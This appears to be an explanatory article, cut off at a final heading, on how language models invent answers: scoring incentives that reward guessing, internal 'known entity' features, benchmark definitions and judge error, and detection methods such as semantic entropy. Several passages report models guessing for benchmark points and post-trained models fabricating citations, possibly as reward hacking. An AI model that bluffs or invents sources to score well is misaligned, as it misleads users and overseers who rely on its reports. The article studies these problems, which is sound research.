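After pretraining, developers choose among versions of a model partly by their test scores. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If the model has a probability $q$ of being right, its expected score for answering is $q$. Guessing therefore raises the expected score even for a birthday the model doesn't know, where the chance of being right is 1 in 365.

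Kalai and colleagues propose taking off $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer, where $t$ is a threshold set by the tester. Answering then has an expected score of

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only when $q$ is greater than $t$. For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points:

| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
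| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −2.99 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The ranking of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA depends on whether wrong answers are penalized. o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but with a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, it would average −2.10 points per question against −0.46 for GPT-5-mini. With instructions to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, so its lower score had come from abstaining more.

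Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer and the tenth gave only partial credit. Some benchmarks do penalise errors, but developers seldom use them as headline results. The review shows an incentive to guess, but not how much of the guessing in current models comes from it. Measuring that would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

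### Whether new scoring would be enough

Kalai and colleagues tested their proposal on four models from 2025, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tried to reduce errors by having each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. The table gives average scores per question. The last three columns use a penalty of 1, which makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Penalty, rule not stated | Penalty, rule stated | Penalty, rule stated, with check |
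|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised every score when the scoring included a stated penalty. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

Stating the rule also made the models abstain more, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. Telling a model the penalty for an error doesn't enable it to judge how likely it is to be wrong. New scoring could still help indirectly by giving developers a reason to train models to abstain. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold in their prompts.

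Errors in the answer key limit any scoring rule. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that a model that rightly abstains on a faulty question scores lower than one that repeats the key's mistake.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) makes the more basic objection that a transformer can't tell a weak pattern from missing information, and that "I do not know" has "no internal correlate" in the model. On this view, the model has only learned to say it doesn't know in certain contexts, and no incentive can make it do so reliably. Experiments on the inside of models have found such a correlate, though it often fails to prevent an invented answer.

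### A familiar name without the fact

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a hidden state into many features, to find features that were active for only one of the two groups.

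The clearest features appeared in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, and worked for all four entity types. One was active for "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and another for "Michael Joordan" and *20 Angry Men*.

The researchers tested whether these features affect the answer by changing the features' strength while the model ran. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the chat version of the smaller model refuse nearly all of 100 questions, and could make it refuse a question about a famous player. Removing the feature from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly on average, but in one case it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The "unknown" feature also weakened the attention that normally carries an entity's attributes to the end of the prompt. The effects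 were smaller in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It found that the model declines to answer by default, and that features for known entities suppress this refusal. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* notes that these features sometimes suppress it wrongly. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, whose name can be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even when the model lacks the fact the user wants.

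In database terms, the feature indicates whether there is a row for the name, but not whether the requested field is filled in. This could explain why a model declines to describe an invented person but makes up a birthplace for a real one. A model may therefore be most likely to invent answers about people or things it recognizes but has little information about, though neither study measured how many errors arise this way.

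Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured how often an internal signal fails to stop an answer. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions that had no definite answer or lacked necessary information. Just before each reply, they compared the score of the likeliest token that would begin an answer with that of the likeliest token that would begin an abstention:

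$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}.$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that the model leans towards answering. The sign of $\Delta$ matched what the model did 97.6% of the time. $\Delta$ was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models carried information about whether they could answer. But $\Delta$ was positive for 27% of those questions on average, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model. In one case it was 3.25, which means the answering token was about 26 times as likely as the abstaining one.

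Nguyen and colleagues traced $\Delta$ to a small share of each network's components, typically about 5%. The components that favour answering act in earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that declining is the default, but the two studies used different models, and many of Nguyen and colleagues' questions concerned missing passages or unknowable matters rather than unfamiliar names. A model may have several mechanisms for declining to answer, any of which can fail.

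### How later training can make it worse

Post-training often reduces invention, but some kinds increase it. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can do so when the examples contain facts the model didn't learn in pretraining. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the share of such examples in a set of closed-book questions and answers. The model learned the unfamiliar facts much more slowly than facts that matched what it already knew. As it learned them, its tendency to give false answers to other questions rose in proportion.

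A likely reason is that training on unfamiliar facts also teaches the model to guess. If a model has no information about a person and is trained to write "Leeds" as the birthplace, it learns something about that person, but it also learns to write a city after an unfamiliar name. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews research that supports this. One study found that fine-tuned models answer unfamiliar questions in the style of the unfamiliar examples they were trained on. Another found that newly learned answers became more likely even in unrelated contexts. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own records to query them may therefore get more invented answers about everything else.

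Rewards can have a similar effect. If training rewards only correct final answers, a model gets nothing for declining to answer, just as on a test with no penalty for wrong answers. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* reports that fine-tuning for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. And if people or software reward answers that look well supported without checking the sources, an invented reference can score as well as a real one.

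Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested this last possibility with 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine, some with well-known sources, some with obscure ones and some with none. Across 12 versions of open models, saved at different stages of training, the rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in post-trained models but lowered it in the three base models. Asking for a longer answer without citations had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the increase.

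Naboulsi also trained a scoring model on surface features of citations, such as their number, but not on whether the sources existed. It gave the post-trained models' answers the higher score 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. A developer who used such a score as a training reward would be reinforcing fabrication.

But the study doesn't show that rewards caused the increase. Naboulsi predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, and it didn't. Post-trained models are also better at following instructions, so they may invent citations simply because the prompt requests them. The 56.7% figure is probably also somewhat too high, because the model that checked the citations sometimes failed to find real works. To establish whether rewards cause fabrication, researchers would have to change the reward during training and see whether fabrication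 changed with it.

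## How is fabrication measured?

A test that reports only accuracy can't show how often a model invents answers, because it counts wrong answers and abstentions alike as failures. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 50 |
| Wrong | 35 | 10 |
| Declined to answer | 5 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Hallucination rate | 35/40 = 88% | 10/50 = 20% |
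| Net score | 60 − 35 = 25 | 50 − 10 = 40 |

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly. The net score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, per 100 questions. Model A is more accurate than Model B, but it would put 35 false records into a database, compared with 10 from Model B.

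Some tests calculate the hallucination rate differently, which can change the result substantially. Bang and colleagues divide the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model attempted. On their 5,000 questions drawn from Wikipedia, GPT-4o got 52.6% right and 43.3% wrong and declined the rest. This gives a hallucination rate of 45%, but dividing by the number of questions it did not get right would give 91%. For Llama 3.1 405B, which declined more than half of the questions, the two rates are 27% and 17%.

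Readers also confuse these definitions. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, and describes the rate as wrong answers divided by total answers. But a model that is right 54% of the time can't also be wrong 88% of the time. The 88% applies only to the 46% of questions the model didn't answer correctly, so it was wrong on about 40% of all questions.

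### AA-Omniscience

The definitions in the table come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It is designed to measure how well a model recalls facts and whether it abstains when it lacks the knowledge to answer. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics.

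A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one point, and an abstention scores zero. Kalai and colleagues tried the same one-point penalty on SimpleQA. The hallucination rate counts partly correct answers as "not right", but not as wrong.

When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. A year later the best models were far above zero. In early November 2026, the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* showed Claude Fable 5.1 with the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. These two numbers are enough to work out how often it was wrong:

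$$\text{wrong} = 68 - 46 = 22, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{22}{100 - 68} \approx 69\%.$$

So Fable 5.1 gave a wrong answer to about 22% of all questions, and to about 69% of those it did not get right.

Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of only 11%. If its accuracy is $a$, then $a - 0.11\,(100 - a) = 54$, which gives an accuracy of about 59% and wrong answers to about 5% of all questions. The last column of this table shows what the scores would be if each wrong answer cost three points instead of one:

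| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score | With a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 | 2 |

The gap between the models grows from 8 points to 43. The net score gives true and false records equal and opposite weight, so a heavier penalty would suit anyone for whom a false record does more harm than a true one does good.

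Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. It was not among the top three on net score, so it scored at most about 46, which means it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. It answered only 2% to 4% of all the questions wrongly. It would leave at least 20 more fields in every hundred without a correct value than Fable 5.1 would, but it would fill in far fewer with false values.

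A model can gain accuracy without becoming more reliable. On the first version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an accuracy of 65.4% for Claude Fable 5 and 67.2% for Fable 5.1, but the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. These rates imply that right and wrong answers, as shares of all questions, each rose by about 1.8 percentage points, and the net score stayed at 43.

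Accuracy has continued to rise with newer models. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy in mid-November, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra. Astra had a hallucination rate of 59%, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55%. If the ranking included Fable 5.1, Astra's accuracy was at least about 68%, so it was wrong on at most 19% of all questions and had a net score of at least 49. The most knowledgeable models therefore still guess on most of the questions they can't answer, although the Gemini 4 models show that this isn't inevitable.

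A low hallucination rate is not enough either, because a model can achieve one by declining to answer. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined nearly everything it did not know, which must have been most of the test. Some scores also combine the work of two models. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 with a mechanism that passes messages flagged for safety to Claude Opus 4.8, which happened in about 8% of tasks across the firm's tests. The scores for Fable 5.1 carry a similar label.

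### Short facts and invented names

SimpleQA Verified, which researchers at Google released in 2025, tests short facts with 1,000 questions selected from SimpleQA. They removed repetitive questions and corrected faulty answers. Its main score is an F1 that combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{right}}{\text{all questions} + \text{attempted}}.$$

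Model A in the opening example has an $F_1$ of $120/195$, or 0.62, and Model B has an $F_1$ of $100/160$, or 0.63. The scores are almost equal, although Model A gave more than three times as many wrong answers. One more guess raises $F_1$ on average if its chance of being right is more than half the current $F_1$, so Model A would gain from any guess with more than a 31% chance of being right. The threshold for the net score is 50%.

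Another way to detect fabrication is to ask about things that don't exist, since any details in the answer must be made up. In HalluLens, Bang and colleagues recombined words from the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines to make 8,000 new names, such as *Penapis lusitanica* for an animal. They checked each name against the database that supplied the words. They also had language models make up 1,950 businesses, events and products, and used web searches to confirm that none existed.

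The table shows how often three models from 2024 described such things as real. The last column shows how often they declined the questions drawn from Wikipedia, which they should have been able to answer:

| Model | Recombined names | Newly invented names | Real questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 18.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.5% | 13.4% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.5% | 2.3% | 56.8% |

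The models accepted recombined names much more often, perhaps because each half was familiar. The last column is necessary because a model can pass the test by declining every question. But Claude 3 Sonnet declined as many real questions as Llama and still accepted five times as many recombined names, so a model that often declines does not necessarily recognize made-up names. Giordano and Razniewski found that newer models still fail such tests with made-up entities.

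### Questions built from Wikidata

Invented names show whether a model makes up whole records, but not whether it fills in real records correctly. Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, test this with questions that software builds from Wikidata:

1. The software picks a random entity, giving priority to less common types so that people don't dominate, and takes three facts about it.
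2. It asks the model for an overview of about 200 words that includes those facts. For Robin Williams, they might be his occupation, place of birth and children.
3. It checks whether the model declined. If not, it compares the answer with a description of the entity, giving 70% of the weight to similar meaning and 30% to shared words. If the match is poor, the answer counts as a hallucination about the entity as a whole.
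4. For the remaining answers, other models check each of the three facts.

The researchers ran ten sets of 150 questions on each of 25 models, the newest of them from 2025. These are some of the results:

| Model | Declined | Wrong about the entity | Facts wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.1% | 8.2% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4 | 9.3% | 10.3% | 24.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.9% | 10.3% | 28.8% |
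| GPT-4.1 | 0.3% | 10.8% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2% | 43.6% | 52.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.5% | 60.2% | 51.7% |

The third column leaves out questions that a model declined, and the last covers only answers that passed the comparison with the description. Larger models are much better at describing the right thing, but they improve less on the details. Ghosh and colleagues found a similar pattern in their audit of GPTKB v1.5, where most faulty triples had a real subject and a wrong object.

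The last column overstates fabrication, because the benchmark counts a fact as incorrect if the answer leaves it out. For example, an overview that never mentions Robin Williams's children is incomplete, but it hasn't made up anything about them. The comparison with a description can understate fabrication. It measures whether two texts are about similar things, so an answer full of false details can pass.

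### Checking long answers claim by claim

A long answer can be mostly true and still contain several made-up claims, so researchers split it into claims and check each one instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong. In another part of HalluLens, Bang and colleagues asked models 250 questions that needed at least a paragraph to answer, such as one about the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on the island of Réunion.

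A language model first breaks each sentence of the answer into claims. For example, a sentence about the flag of the Japanese Empress is split into the claims that the flag has a chrysanthemum design and that its background is white. Software then finds the five passages in relevant Wikipedia articles that are most similar to each claim, and a language model judges whether they support it.

Precision is the share of claims that the passages support. On its own, it would reward a model for writing one safe sentence, so the researchers also count how many supported claims the answer contains, up to 32:

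$$\text{recall@32} = \min\!\left(\frac{\text{supported claims}}{32},\, 1\right).$$

An answer with 40 claims, 24 of them supported, has a precision of 60% and a recall of 75%, which combine to an F1 of 0.67. An answer with four claims, all supported, has a precision of 100% but a recall of 12.5%, so its F1 is only 0.22. GPT-4o did best of the 13 models, with a precision of 71% and an F1 of 0.76.

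As with the unsettled claims in LLMpedia, the other 29% of claims were not necessarily false. The test also left out the more obscure half of the difficulty range, where fabrication is most likely, because models would have declined too many of those questions.

### Stated confidence and calibration

All these tests record only whether the model answered. A model can also attach a confidence to each answer, which lets the user decide what to keep. Calibration then means that of the answers with a stated confidence of 75%, about 75% are right. Suppose a model fills in 100 records with these made-up results:

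| Stated confidence | Records | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 50% | 20 | 8 | 40% |

This model is overconfident at every level. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups, weighted by the number of records $n_b$ in each:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|.$$

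Here it is $0.5 \times 15 + 0.3 \times 15 + 0.2 \times 10$, or 14 percentage points. A user who kept only the 50 records marked 95% would expect two or three to be false, but ten would be.

The confidence is still useful because records with higher confidence are more often correct. Keeping all 100 records gives a net score of 32. Dropping those marked 50% raises it to 36, because the model was wrong on most of them. With a penalty of 3 per false record, the best choice is to keep only those marked 95%, which gives a score of 10, compared with −36 for keeping all 100.

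A model that stated 66% confidence for every record would have no calibration error, since 66 of the 100 are correct. But its confidence would be useless for choosing which records to check. A test of stated confidence should therefore report both the calibration error and how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Errors in the tests themselves

Every measure here depends on an answer key. Bang and colleagues checked a subset of the software-generated answers to their Wikipedia questions and found 2.8% of them wrong. With that error rate in the key, a model that answered every question correctly would score 97.2% for accuracy. Its hallucination rate by AA-Omniscience's definition would be 100%, because every question it "missed" would count as a wrong answer. As models improve, faulty questions make up a growing share of their apparent errors. In October 2026 Artificial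 Analysis (2026) revised ambiguous and erroneous questions for version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, though no revision is likely to find them all.

The judges, which are usually language models too, make mistakes of their own. In HalluLens, the judge of short answers was 95.6% accurate at spotting hallucinations, but the claim-by-claim method agreed with people in only 76.8% of cases. In KGHaluBench, the agreement was 79% for the comparison with the description and 88% for single facts. If $r$ is the true share of false answers, $s$ is the share of false answers that the judge catches and $f$ is the share of true answers that it wrongly calls false, the measured share is

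$$r_{\text{measured}} = r\,s + (1 - r)\,f.$$

With $s = 95\%$ and $f = 5\%$, a true rate of 50% is measured as 50%, because the two kinds of mistake cancel. A true rate of 2% is measured as 6.8%, more than three times the true value. A judge that was accurate enough for the models of 2024 may therefore be too inaccurate for models that are seldom wrong. The same problem affects KGHaluBench's figure of 8.2% for GPT-5, because the judge's rate of disagreement with people was more than twice that figure.

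In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked models for a biography of himself and marked the results, which avoided the problem of doubtful answer keys. He then used five models as judges, giving them a list of the false statements he had found and asking which appeared in each biography. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.29 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.93 for Gemini 3 Pro. This task was easier than finding errors, because the judges already knew which false statements to look for.

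Models may also have seen the questions in training. Artificial Analysis publishes only a small part of AA-Omniscience. When version 1.1 came out, the net scores of 86 models differed by only 0.2 points on average between the public and private questions. That is weak evidence against leaks, because the firm had just replaced the public questions and chosen the new ones to match the private set. A gap that appeared later would be more informative. HalluLens instead generates new questions from Wikipedia for each test, and a given model's results varied by only about one percentage point between runs.

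### Why a rate doesn't carry over to another database

GPT-5's results vary widely between tests, much of which is due to what each test counts, though the questions also differ in difficulty. GPT-5 made no errors in Monperrus's biography. In KGHaluBench, it was wrong about the entity in 8% of the answers it gave, and got wrong or left out 24% of the facts in the rest. On AA-Omniscience, its hallucination rate was roughly 80% or higher, more than three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku. For version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and that change alone lowered net scores by an average of 2 points.

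Developers' own figures can differ even more. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% later that afternoon. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the released model's performance. Neither figure can be compared with the 59% that Artificial Analysis found for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came from a different test.

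Even with one definition and one model, the fabrication rate depends on what the database contains. Suppose a model gives false values for 2% of well-known entities and 30% of obscure ones. In a catalogue where 90% of the entities are well known, 4.8% of the values will be false. That rises to 27.2% if 90% are obscure. The ranking of models can also change with the subject. In the first AA-Omniscience results, Claude Opus 4.1 was the most reliable on law, GPT-5.1 on business and Grok 4 on health.

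The more direct approach is to have the model fill in a random sample of the records one needs and check its answers by hand. If 10 of 200 are false, the measured rate is 5%, and the true rate for that database is probably between about 3% and 9%.

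## Can invented answers be spotted without a reference source?

Checking a sample of records by hand shows roughly how many are false, but it doesn't identify the false ones outside the sample. To find those without checking every record, researchers look for signs that the model is guessing. The most widely used sign is that its answers to the same question vary. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, at least two had to be wrong, and a reader could tell this without knowing the right one.

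Sampling checks send a model the same request several times, at a temperature above zero, and measure how much the answers disagree. Most samples repeat a fact the model has learned well, because the model gives that fact a high probability. When the model hasn't learned the fact well, it spreads the probability over many values, so the samples differ.

### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, applied this idea to whole passages:

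1. The model writes a passage at temperature zero. This is the text to check.
2. It writes 20 more passages from the same prompt at temperature 1.
3. A language model compares each sentence of the first passage with each of the 20 others and answers the question "Is the sentence supported by the context above?"
4. A "yes" counts as 0, a "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The average is the sentence's score, and a high score suggests fabrication.

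If 16 of the 20 passages don't support a birth date and the other four do, the sentence scores 0.8.

The researchers tested SelfCheckGPT on 238 passages that GPT-3 had written in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people. Annotators found that 73% of the 1,908 sentences were at least partly inaccurate. The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all thresholds for flagging a sentence. Flagging at random would score 73, GPT-3's own token probabilities scored up to 87.5, and SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4. A version that needs much less computation, which only checks for words that are rare in the other samples, scored 85.6.

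Manakul and colleagues also replaced the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. This hardly changed how well the method found inaccurate sentences, but it raised the correlation with people's ratings of whole passages from 0.78 to 0.86. So the samples did nearly as well as a short reference text. However, GPT-3 was wrong far more often than current models, and much of what it made up changed from sample to sample.

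### Semantic entropy

Short answers can differ in wording but not in meaning, as with "Paris" and "It's Paris". Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore grouped answers by meaning before measuring how much they disagreed. They sampled ten answers to each question. A language model then judged whether one answer implied another, and two answers went into the same group if each implied the other. With $M$ samples and $n_c$ of them in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

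$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c \frac{n_c}{M}\ln\frac{n_c}{M}.$$

This is the version for models that don't reveal their probabilities. Another version weights the groups by token probabilities and performs about equally well.

Suppose a model answers a question about Conti's birthplace ten times, with seven samples for Florence, two for Rome and one for Naples. The entropy is

$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 \text{ nats},$$

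where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten different answers would give 2.30 nats. Ten identical answers give zero, and this is true whether all ten are "Florence" or all ten are "Rome". A false answer that never changes therefore gets the same score as a well-known fact.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They aim to detect only what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. (The term isn't settled. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" for errors that recur however the question is worded.)

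AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Across six open models and five sets of questions, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning. Some mistakes came from the grouping. Llama 2 correctly said that the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service in 1998, but some samples gave the full date, 1 October 1998. The software put these in a separate group and flagged the answer.

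### Results with newer models

Those models date from 2023 or earlier, and Tan and colleagues' results suggest that sampling checks should find a smaller share of the errors in larger models. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested semantic entropy on four models, including GPT-5.4, with ten samples per question. For 39% to 99% of the questions that models answered wrongly, depending on the dataset, all ten samples fell into a single group. On 200 finance and law questions from AA-Omniscience, answered closed-book, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.507 for GPT-5.4, practically chance.

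The grouping method explains some of these failures. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings, which can merge two answers that differ in a single figure. The 99% came from questions about financial texts. On those questions, a score that used the degrees of similarity directly reached 0.750 for GPT-5.4, compared with 0.492 for the score based on groups, so the samples must have differed. But on the AA-Omniscience questions, the similarity score reached only 0.538, which suggests that most of the errors there really were stable.

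Results on other questions are better. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.85 for agreement among samples on hard science and mathematics problems. How well a sampling check works seems to depend heavily on the model and the subject, so users would need to test it on some of their own records first.

### Majority voting

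Voting chooses the most common answer from the same samples instead of flagging doubtful ones. Like self-search, it fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one.

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested voting on 198 hard science problems. Voting raised overall accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for a small Qwen model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for a small Llama model, but it lowered accuracy on 57% of the individual problems for Qwen and 66% for Llama. Overall accuracy still rose because a few problems gained as much as 70 points. Gui and colleagues found that going from 9 to 17 votes raised accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.6 points on a large set of graduate-level questions.

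A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had a medical system answer each multiple-choice question eight times, mainly using the model Qwen3 8B. On MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, 746 questions got the same answer all eight times, and 100 of those answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

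To find these errors, Wang and colleagues compared the eight explanations, expecting them to give the same reason when the answer was correct. They also had the system retrieve documents that might contradict the answer, then asked the question again. Wrong answers changed more often (14% to 26.5% of the time) than right ones (3.3% to 5.5%), but most wrong answers stayed the same. With both checks, the system could answer about 55% of the unanimous questions with an error rate of 9.0%. The gain is modest, and the method still needs a reference source, in this case a medical library.

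### Changing the context

A model that repeats a wrong answer each time it is asked the same question may still change that answer when other text in the prompt changes. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, test this by putting a neutral sentence on the same topic before the question. For a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they added "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career," which gives no hint of the answer. On one benchmark, such sentences neither raised nor lowered overall accuracy.

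They collected 30 answers to the original question and 30 with added sentences, then compared the two sets. Their measure, cross-contextual consistency or C3, is

$$\text{C3}(x) = 1 - D\big(P(Y \mid x),\, P^{\mathcal{E}}(Y \mid x)\big),$$

where $P(Y \mid x)$ is the distribution of answers to question $x$, $P^{\mathcal{E}}$ is the distribution with added sentences, and $D$ is the distance between them on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the averages for 16 models:

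| Check | AUROC, SimpleQA Verified | Calibration error, SimpleQA Verified | AUROC, school statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral context (C3) | 0.823 | 0.166 | 0.597 |
| Repeating the question | 0.792 | 0.393 | 0.577 |
| Rewording the question | 0.773 | 0.411 | 0.547 |
| Stated confidence | 0.490 | 0.778 | 0.496 |

C3 ranked answers better than plain resampling did, but only by two or three points. Its advantage in calibration is larger but matters less, because a user with some checked answers can rescale a badly calibrated score, while rescaling can't improve a poor ranking.

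C3 can catch an error that resampling misses if the model repeats one wrong answer to the bare question but switches when another sentence comes first. The averages don't show how often this happens. Wu and colleagues call questions "biased" when the error persists in every context, and found many of them in school statistics, where C3 did little better than chance. C3 can also miss errors that resampling would catch. If a model guesses equally widely with and without the added sentence, the two distributions are alike and C3 can be high, so it makes sense to check the spread of the original answers as well.

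The added text has to be neutral, because misleading text changes right answers too. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When the prompt included misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%. An answer that changes under this kind of pressure may therefore well have been true. Right answers held up better when the model also knew related facts, but measuring this required the correct answers to about eight related questions for each fact, which someone without a reference source doesn't have.

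### Stated confidence, token probabilities and internal activations

Three other signals need little or no resampling. The simplest is the confidence the model states when asked. In Wu and colleagues' tests, this was close to useless on all six benchmarks, which ranged from general knowledge to computer code. AUROCs were between 0.490 and 0.542, and models often gave wrong answers a confidence near 100%. Most of the models were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

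A less direct method shows the model its own sampled answers, asks whether the main one is true, and uses the probability the model assigns to "True". This method averaged 0.698 in Farquhar and colleagues' tests and improved with model size. But the prompt included worked examples from the same set of questions, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on a new subject.

Token probabilities can reveal uncertainty even when every sample gives the same answer, because the model may have given that answer only a moderate probability. Pawar and colleagues combined the probabilities from all ten samples into one score. For GPT-5.4, it reached 0.721 on the AA-Omniscience questions, where semantic entropy had failed, but it ranged from 0.560 to 0.812 across datasets. Depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of the wrong answers that never varied still looked more certain than the typical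 right answer. The threshold needs resetting for each kind of question, and some companies restrict access to the probabilities.

Developers with access to a model's internals can train a classifier on its hidden states, using answers already marked right or wrong. This can in principle detect stable errors, but Farquhar and colleagues' classifier averaged only 0.687, and it did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. It may have learned what difficult questions look like in one dataset. The same doubt applies to probes for hidden knowledge.

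Tan and colleagues tested four types of error detection and found that all of them were poor at detecting self-consistent errors, where a model gives the same wrong answer each time it is sampled, though a probe that used a second model improved detection. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that estimate semantic entropy without repeated sampling. These save money but should miss the same errors, since they are trained to predict semantic entropy, which is zero when the answer doesn't change.

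### Checking an answer with follow-up questions

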